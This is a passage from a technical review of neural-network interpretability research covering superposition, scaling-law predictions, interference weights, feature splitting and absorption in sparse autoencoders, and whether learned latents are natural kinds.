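The neurons were active together, so they were not simply dividing the compound's uses among themselves. But each might represent a single, broader property. For example, one neuron could represent medical terms, another measurements and a third fixed phrases, and only "blood pressure" would activate all three. In that case, the three neurons would represent only three features. Gurnee and others saw their result as evidence of superposition, but they did not try to find more features than neurons.

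In middle layers, they also found single neurons that detected contexts such as French text or program code. Some neurons may therefore represent mostly one feature, as happens with the most important features in the toy models. Removing one French neuron raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion, so even a neuron that detects a property well may account for only a small part of the model's use of that property.

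### A prediction about model size

The most quantitative prediction concerns scaling laws, the regular decline of a language model's loss as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out what superposition implies for how loss depends on width, the number of dimensions m. They used the ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy models, but made some features more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay discouraged it, while a reversed version that pulled each feature's vector towards length one encouraged it.

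Under weak superposition, a network of width m represents only roughly the m most frequent features. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features it does not represent. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and α is greater than 1, this total falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

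Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference. If only feature j is active, with value 1, its interference with feature i adds about (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the squared error, where wᵢ and wⱼ are unit vectors in the two features' directions. In a network of width m, the squared dot products of wⱼ with any m perpendicular unit vectors add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If wⱼ points in a random direction, these squared dot products all have the same average, which must be 1/m. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

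Simulations with 10,240 features and widths m from 8 to 1,024 agreed with this. For three very different frequency distributions, the loss fell as a power of 1/m, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The exponent stayed near 1 as long as the frequencies were not too uneven. When they were more uneven, with α above 1.5, it rose to roughly 2(α − 1), apparently because the loss then came mostly from rare features at small angles to one another. Liu and colleagues could explain the two extremes but did not solve the model mathematically.

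To apply the theory to language models, they treated each token as a feature and its vector in the unembedding matrix, or output head, as the feature's direction. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so the predicted exponent is 1. They measured the loss of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They then fitted

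L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width, such as the unpredictability of language itself. It has a separate value for each combination of model family and text collection, which makes 16 values in addition to C and a. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They also derived an exponent from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The size-dependent part of these models' loss falls as N^−0.35, where N is the number of parameters, and N grows as m^2.52, where m is the width. The exponent for width is therefore 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06. This value and the earlier 0.91 are both close to 1, though each is about two error margins below it. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 percent of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50 percent for an exponent of 1.

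### What the matching exponent leaves open

Shi and colleagues raise three objections. A language model may represent many properties that are not tokens, so tokens may be the wrong features to count. The study examined only the output head, not the layers where most of the computation takes place. A matching exponent also does not establish what causes the loss to fall.

The evidence from the output head is also weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in strong superposition because every token has a nonzero vector and there are far more tokens than dimensions, but an untrained head with random weights would meet both conditions. They also found that the average squared overlap between token vectors roughly follows 1/m, which is the average for random vectors in m dimensions, although they considered the data too noisy to fit a line.

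A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that n unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00128, while random vectors average 0.00130. Training can raise the overlap considerably, for instance by clustering related words, but it cannot lower it much. The 1/m pattern in the head therefore follows almost entirely from the architecture, and the prediction about the loss is the part that could more easily have been wrong.

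Other theories can also explain the loss. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m because many units do the same job and their independent errors average out. They argue that this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. The wider models in the study also have more layers and parameters. A theory in which loss depends only on the number of parameters would fit the data about equally well if its exponent were around 0.36.

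Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss depends on the number of layers. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate to the part that depends on width, because designers choose width and depth in roughly balanced proportions. That would explain why the exponent is near 1, but it also means the exponent does not isolate the effect of width.

According to Shi and colleagues, a better test is whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. For example, one could train models that differ only in width on artificial text with chosen token frequencies. If α rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the exponent relating loss to width should stay near 1 under strong superposition. If the loss comes from ignored features instead, that exponent should double from 0.2 to 0.4.

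This would not rule out the theory of averaged errors, which also predicts an exponent of 1. To rule it out, researchers would have to change the overlaps at a fixed width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Liu and colleagues did something similar in their toy model, where networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss at the same width. In a language model, the test should include the middle layers, but researchers would first need to know which features to measure there.

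### Connections that serve no function

If features share dimensions, the connections between them must share weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that some of the resulting connections serve no purpose.

Suppose a network has to copy three features to three outputs, but the values must pass through a two-dimensional layer. With three dimensions, each feature would connect to its own output with weight 1 and to the other outputs with weight 0. In two dimensions, the network can arrange the features in a triangle, and the effective weights become

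| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Output 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Output 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The weights of −½ are interference weights. They exist only because the three directions overlap, and they do not help with copying. The ReLU again removes their effect when a single feature is active, but if features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the model outputs only ½ for each.

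Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference weights in general. One compares the actual connections with those of an ideal network that does not have to compress its features. The other removes each connection in turn and counts it as interference if the loss does not rise. The definitions can disagree, because an ideal network with more room may also learn useful connections that the compressed network never had.

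The researchers trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions to see what interference weights look like. When they trained two models from different random starting points, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections between latents and output tokens in one-layer language models.

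This pattern favours superposition over rotation, because perpendicular features would leave no interference weights however one rotated them. But the evidence is only suggestive. Connections could also differ between language models because the latents do not exactly match the models' features. Incomplete training may contribute too, since the toy model most resembled the language models when the researchers stopped its training early. They describe the whole note as preliminary and have low confidence in its claims.

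### Reading circuits from weights

Interference weights would make circuits hard to read even for someone who had found all the right features, because a list of the connections between these features would mix those that are part of the network's algorithm with those that arise only because the features' directions overlap.

Ignoring small weights does not solve the problem of interference, because useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, they appeared to overlap for a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions that had to compute a more complicated function than copying.

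Testing each connection by removing it takes too much compute in a large model, because two layers with ten million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them. The researchers therefore tried measures that need less compute, such as the size of a weight, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These looked more promising when judged by how much useful computation they preserved than by how many useful connections they found, because missing a few unimportant connections does little harm.

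The problem was also a main reason the same research group turned to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most interference weights transmit nothing. But a graph for one prompt does not describe what the circuit does in general. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to a general description.

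Discarding interference weights may also be unsafe, because they are part of the network and can affect its output when an unusual combination of features is active. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think it likely that research on whether an AI system has the right goals can mostly ignore these weights, but are not fully convinced.

### Networks with less need for superposition

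Another way to test the hypothesis is to build networks with enough dimensions that features don't need to share them. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Stevinson and others trained small classifiers on artificial data with a known number of classes. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 adversarial attacks failed. This supports the hypothesis in cases where the number of features is known. A similar experiment on a language model would require knowing how many dimensions the model needs.

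Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons for each token. Extra neurons add little computation in such a model if they are rarely active, so the model gains less from using one neuron for several features. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

They do describe a related experiment by Kong and others, who split neurons into several sub-neurons with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially where each neuron had originally represented many features. This is consistent with features interfering harmfully when they share neurons. But splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well, so the improvement might partly reflect some other benefit of having more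 neurons.

Superposition may matter more in some kinds of network than in others. Yıldırım studied a transformer that forecasts time series, found that widening the dictionary changed performance by only 0.214 percent on average, and concluded that the model does not need superposition to forecast well. The study covered only one type of layer in one model, and the small effect of widening the dictionary does not prove that the model has few features. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about language models hold for all transformers.

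Weight-sparse transformers are language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few others. Barez and colleagues class this training among the methods meant to make models interpretable by design. Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition without reducing a model's capabilities.

Simple, readable circuits in a weight-sparse model would show that it can perform the task without much sharing of neurons between features, but an ordinary model may have learned a different solution, so they would not show that it uses superposition. Comparing sparse models of different widths would be more informative. If ordinary neurons are polysemantic only because their features are rotated, a sparse model of the same width has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If ordinary models represent more features than they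 have neurons, the sparse model must either be wider or lose some features, and its loss should improve markedly with extra width even when the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Sparse weights might also make training harder for unrelated reasons, and the comparison would have to account for this.

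## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

When researchers enlarge the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), one latent often splits into several that are more specific. This may mean that the larger dictionary resolves finer features of the network, or it may be a side effect of how SAEs are trained.

### What the objective assumes

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions. For an activation vector x,

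f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), x′ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length one, and b_d and b_e are constant vectors. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for activity at a price λ.

The sum in the decoder is based on the assumption that features add, and the penalty on the assumption that few are active at once. The design also depends on each feature being one-dimensional, because a latent can only contribute a multiple of one fixed direction. Training an SAE does not test these assumptions, since it produces a list of single directions for any activations, even ones that lie on a circle.

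The L1 penalty also makes latents too weak. If a latent should have activity 1, the penalised loss (1 − a)² + λa is smallest when its activity a is 1 − λ/2. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants that avoid this. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs apply this limit on average over a batch. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero below a learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents. All of them still give each latent one direction and limit how many are active.

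### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues first reported splitting in a one-layer transformer. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. With 4,096 latents, it had three, of which one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, it had many more.

The digit latent also gave much less support to another digit as the next token. This makes sense because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, without using the model's predictions, so the match between what activates the latent and its effect on the next token is good evidence that the model itself makes this distinction. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical text promoted words such as "denominator",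 and a more specific one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. Many of these features would be so similar that a small dictionary would cover a cluster of them with one latent. Splitting would then be like an increase in resolution, and it would stop once every feature had its own latent. They also saw that some latents merged as the dictionary grew while others split, so the latents did not form a simple tree. Finer resolution alone does not explain this pattern.

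### Merging features to save activity

Pressure for sparsity can produce specific latents even when the network has no finer features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed this for pairs of features in which one implies the other, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is u + v, and for other words that start with S it is u. The natural solution has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short". But the SAE can also give the "short" latent the direction u + v and set the encoder direction of the "starts with S" latent to u − v. On "short", the dot product is (u − v)·(u + v) = 0, so the "starts with S" latent does not fire and the "short" latent reconstructs the whole activation. On other words that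 start with S, the "starts with S" latent works as before. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent on "short" instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

For intermediate solutions, in which the "short" latent has the direction v + δu, the average activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. In their toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25 percent of cases and the specific one in 5 percent, so full absorption (δ = 1) lowers the activity from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the merged direction to be longer than one. If its length must be one, the latent has to fire with strength √2, and the total is 0.27, which is still an improvement. The SAE in the experiment did learn the merged solution, whereas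 it recovered all the features correctly when they were independent.

The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent strongly impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

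Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope collection. It was more common in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active, as expected if sparsity pressure causes it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent accounts for most of the effect.

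Some splits don't involve absorption. One SAE had separate latents for words with a capital L and a lowercase l, and the two together identified the letter much better than either did alone. This kind of split is harmless if researchers know about it. Absorption is worse because the general latent still appears to detect the letter but has seemingly arbitrary exceptions.

Sparsity can also favour merging independent features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. This merging is called feature composition, and it can continue as the dictionary grows, since ten colours and ten shapes have 100 combinations. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more specific latents simply because it has room for more combinations.

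### Tiling a curved feature

A third explanation applies to features with several dimensions, such as the circles that researchers have found representing the months of the year. If an SAE places n latents evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one can be active at a time, a point midway between two latents is π/n radians from the nearest one. The best reconstruction of that point has an error of sin(π/n), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

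If two latents may be active, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. But more latents still lower the L1 penalty, because a point midway between two neighbours requires a total activity of 1/cos(π/n):

| Latents on the circle | Largest error with one active | Largest total activity with two active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 |

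Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved general versions of both effects. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and strength t, and at most k latents may be active for it. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε is at least

C·(t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. For a feature with eight dimensions and two active latents, the exponent is 3, and halving the error takes about eight times as many. If k is at least d, then d latents are enough. (The proof lets latents have negative activity, so a real SAE may need up to twice as many.) They also proved that under the L1 penalty, adding a direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss even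 if the existing latents already span that subspace.

Splitting is therefore unavoidable for such features if the budget is small and the reconstruction has to be accurate. In an experiment with artificial features, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90 percent of each feature's reconstruction. When they cut the total number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for features with 16 dimensions but stayed near 8 for features with four. This is what the theorem suggests, although the extra latents did not keep the reconstruction error from rising.

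The theorem assumes that the feature can take every direction within some small region of its subspace, which isn't true of a feature with a limited set of values. Twelve months need at most twelve latents, however the months are arranged, and in earlier experiments the weekday circle behaved like seven separate states. In a published SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months. Twelve fixed points would not need that many, so some of them probably respond to particular contexts or other properties of the words.

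The encoder also affects whether SAEs tile curved features in practice. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from artificial circles and spheres. When all points were equally far from the centre, adding latents kept improving the SAEs even with dozens of latents on a circle and at least 10,000 on some spheres. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature's intensity varied, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. The counts of 32 and 8 in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment, before the budget became tight for the larger features, are also two per dimension.

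The likely reason is that a latent fires when the activation's component along one direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent responds to points within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1 from the origin, but within 63 degrees at distance 2. It therefore can't respond to only a narrow section of the curve at every intensity. The proof about the L1 penalty avoids this problem because it uses the best activities for each input separately, which an ordinary encoder can't compute.

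If SAEs tiled curves finely, many latents would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope and found few. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired. This is evidence against fine tiling of circles, since neighbours would have a cosine of 0.98 if 32 latents tiled a circle. It does not rule out coarse tiling, because with eight latents the cosine is only 0.71.

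### Stitching dictionaries together

To find out what a larger SAE adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The new latent can then replace the old ones it overlaps with.

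Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Adding latents below this threshold tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

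Smaller SAEs are thus incomplete, and overly coarse latents account for only part of their error. The largest SAE showed no sign of being complete either, since the last doubling, to 98,304 latents, still lowered the error by 6 percent, compared with 18 percent for the first. However, the cosine threshold is only a rough test of novelty. A latent that merges three perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel although it contains nothing new.

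The other latents overlapped with existing ones. Some were the more specific versions that splitting would produce, but others resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggests they were compositions of those latents. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the large SAEs instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E.

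Given descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with their closest matches in that SAE hardly affected the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues concluded that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic but made up of smaller meaningful parts.

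But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so a typical latent may also contain something of its own. The result fits composition, in which the SAE merges separate features so that fewer latents are active. It also fits a real feature for Einstein that shares part of its direction with the features for scientists and Germans. Deciding between these explanations would require testing whether the model uses the part specific to Einstein, for instance by removing the shared parts and checking whether the rest still promotes facts about him. The evidence still counts against the conjecture about an ideal set of features, because enlarging the dictionary seems to add both new information and new combinations of old information.

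### Dictionaries designed to split less

Several newer SAEs are each designed to remove one suspected cause of splitting. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If the latent for "short" is not in the smallest dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" has to fire on that word, so absorption no longer lowers the training loss. According to *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), this only partly solves the problem.

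Cao and colleagues' design assigns latents to parents and lets a latent fire only if its parent does. The "short" latent therefore cannot fire in place of its parent, "starts with S". Training also requires each level of the tree to reconstruct the activations together with the levels above it. They report that the design matches or exceeds the best existing SAEs on splitting, absorption and composition.

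Cao and colleagues also show that it is easy to mistake a coincidence for a hierarchy. A common test counts one latent as the parent of another if it is active almost whenever the other is. By this test, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was the parent of one that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", only because the time latent was weakly active on those words too. They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a probe for the more specific concept. Their tree gives each latent a single parent, so it could not place "Einstein" under both scientists and Germans.

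Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace SAE, called SASA, addresses features with several dimensions. It arranges latents in groups and limits the number of active groups instead of active latents, so an active group can use all its dimensions without counting further toward the limit. For GPT-2, they used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time, and compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same total number of directions.

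| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption of concept families, such as months or colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

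SASA had less than half as much first-letter absorption and about half as much concept-family absorption, but its reconstructions lost about four times as much performance (1.3 against 0.3 percent), and its units were harder to describe. Part of the improvement on concept families comes from counting a whole group as one unit. When the researchers reduced the groups from six directions to two, concept-family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. First-letter absorption, which they measured on individual latents, rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 percent on average, so the first-letter improvement does not depend much on large groups.

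Larger groups can also hide several features in one unit. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which lay in different parts of its six-dimensional space. In tests with artificial data, groups matched to one-dimensional features kept about four dimensions, despite a penalty meant to shrink the groups to the right size. The researchers acknowledge that finding a subspace does not reveal which directions inside it are meaningful.

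These experiments favour the sparsity explanation for absorption, since changing how SAEs limit activity reduces it. They are weaker evidence that curved features cause splitting, because SASA also reduced absorption for first letters, which are not an obvious case of a curved feature. The best evidence for finer features in the network is still that some split latents, such as the one for base64 digits, have distinct effects on its predictions. The three explanations are compatible, and a large SAE probably contains splits of all three kinds.

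### Whether splitting has a predictable rate

The idea of finer features does not by itself predict how fast latents will split, because nobody knows how many features exist at each level of detail. Absorption gives the direction of the effect, since it should increase with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a minimum number of latents for a given error, but their proof does not show how an SAE divides its latents among features.

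Michaud and colleagues come closest to predicting a rate. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that giving n latents to a feature reduces its loss to 1/n^β. The SAE then has to divide N latents among the features so that the total loss is as small as possible. If β is larger than α, the number of features it finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, further splitting of common features pays better than finding rare ones, and the number of features grows only as

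N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with β = 0.05 and α = 0.34, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about six times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Both exponents are unknown. The value β = 0.05 comes from artificial spheres without variation in intensity. With such variation, the loss levels off so early that β is effectively infinite and the problem disappears. Michaud and colleagues offer two guesses for α. For the first, 0.07 to 0.34, they assumed that features follow the same distribution as whatever causes language models to improve with size. They based the second, 0.5 to 0.7, on how often Gemma Scope latents fire, which falls roughly as 1/i^0.57 to 1/i^0.74. But the exponent in their own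 formula is 1 + α, so these firing exponents would make α negative, which the model does not allow. They leave open whether real SAEs split in this wasteful way.

The stitching results allow a rough estimate of the rate. If the 768 latents of the smallest SAE represent 768 different features and the next SAE adds 657, doubling the dictionary multiplies the number of features by 1.86. That corresponds to growth as N^0.9, slightly slower than proportional. The estimate uses only one doubling, between very small dictionaries, and depends on the threshold of 0.7. It was also made after the SAEs were trained. A real prediction would require estimating α and β on small SAEs and then calculating, before training a much larger SAE, how many novel latents it will contain.

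## Whether learned features are natural kinds

A sparse autoencoder divides a network's activity by whether a given latent is active. This division might reflect a real unit of the network or only a convenient way of sorting its activity. Philosophers of science discuss the same question in work on natural kinds.

### Clusters of properties and their causes

A natural kind is a real grouping rather than an arbitrary or conventional one. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), contrasts the atoms of beryllium with the atoms of all elements whose English names start with "b". If a sample is beryllium, one can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin and much else, but one can infer almost nothing from an element's initial. Philosophers call a category projectible if it supports such inferences.

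In 1989 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a mechanism keeps them in balance. No single property has to be present in every member. This fits living cells, whose parts regulate one another, but it is a stretch to say that a mechanism inside a beryllium atom regulates its properties. Khalidi therefore prefers a simpler account that requires only that causes hold the cluster together. Having four protons causes many of beryllium's other properties, given the right conditions. Its melting point, for instance, exists only where many atoms are together. Khalidi describes kinds as nodes in recurring causal networks, meaning properties that are linked to many others and tend to start causal chains.

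For a latent, the members of the supposed kind are the occasions on which it is active. The cluster would consist of something about the text, a contribution along the latent's direction, and an effect on the model's output. This suggests four tests:

- The latent should recur when researchers train the SAE again from different random weights, since a real grouping does not depend on accidents of the method.
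- It should recur in other networks. Khalidi requires kinds to be repeatable, unlike the French Revolution. A feature that recurs in many texts within one network already meets that requirement, so this test is for kinds of wider scope.
- It should support inferences about texts that nobody used to describe it.
- It should play a causal role in the network.

### Recurrence across training runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine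 similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and 30 percent were shared between two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

A realist can answer that there are more real features than latents, so each run finds a different sample of them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) suggested that different runs may find partly different but equally "correct" sets. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of appearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would still be unique to the first run after eight more. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 percent of latents were still unique. The runs therefore do not sample evenly from a shared set of features, and many of the unshared latents must be either very unlikely finds or products of a single run. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the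 rarest tended to be unique to one.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also paired the latents of separately trained SAEs, and for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M the consistency score was 0.80. This score is the average cosine of the paired decoder directions, not the share of latents that matched. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80, but only half of the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. The score also leaves out the encoder, counts opposite directions as a match, and is above zero even for unrelated dictionaries, because the pairing picks the most similar partners available.

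The SAEs differed too. Song and colleagues used about 16,000 latents on the residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose used twice as many on an MLP layer and found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. Their SAEs probably did agree more, since 83 percent of the pairs had a cosine above about 0.58. But Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most stable, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs.

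Both found that common latents are more stable. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. They also adapted a theorem that says when two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, a dictionary in which different sparse combinations never give the same activation, and data that cover enough combinations of latents. SAEs trained on language models do not reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem does not guarantee that their latents are unique.

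Runs can disagree even when there are real features to find. In an experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents matched the true features closely, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. This is because several slightly different latents can match one feature about equally well. Agreement between runs is therefore stronger evidence for a latent than disagreement is against it.

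### Recurrence across networks

To compare latents from two networks, researchers have to look at where each latent is active in the same texts, or at what effects each latent has. They cannot use the angle between the latents' directions, because each network has its own activation space.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the claim that features are universal. The strong version holds that all models converge on the same basic units. The weak version holds that the units depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so only models that are alike in these respects will share them. Features could be natural kinds even if the strong version is false. A feature that appears only in transformers trained on English text could be as real as a trait that appears only in desert plants.

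Ronge and colleagues found a latent for coffee in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that responded to English, German and Japanese text, much as Anthropic's latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had responded to one subject in several languages. This shows that different networks have latents of a similar type, but the example is hand-picked and does not match a particular latent in one network with one in another. The circle of months is a better case because it appears in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The circle is an arrangement of several directions, and the networks differ in how well they can use it.

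A few good matches are not enough to estimate what share of a network's features is universal. Researchers would have to choose latents at random from one network, look for matches in another, and compare the results with those for untrained networks. That comparison matters because even two untrained networks could have matching latents for particular words, since both receive the same words as input.

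### Inferences about new texts

Researchers usually test whether a latent supports inferences by having a language model describe it from some of the texts that activate it, then predict from that description which other texts will activate it. Paulo and Belrose did this with 100 texts that activated each latent and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 (random guessing would give about 0.5), and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8. Latents shared by more runs scored higher on average, but some that were hard to find again also scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.87.

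An average score can hide serious errors. Ronge and colleagues studied a latent automatically described as "references to coffee" that also fired on "coffin". Another supposedly responded to discussions of climate change but was active on 97 percent of tokens. A third, described as responding to drinks such as wine and coffee, fired after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", and did not fire on the word "coffee" alone.

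Such failures refute the description, but the latent may still be a natural kind, because a neural network's natural kinds need not match human concepts. "Words containing *coff*" would support better predictions than "references to coffee", and that category may well be useful to a network that reads text in fragments.

It is more worrying when several latents share one subject and nothing distinguishes them. Ronge and colleagues found five latents about coffee in a single layer of Llama 3.1. For each, they chose ten terms that fitted its description especially well, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. One could infer from any of these latents that a text was probably about coffee, but the finer differences in their descriptions had little predictive value.

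### Random networks and random dictionaries

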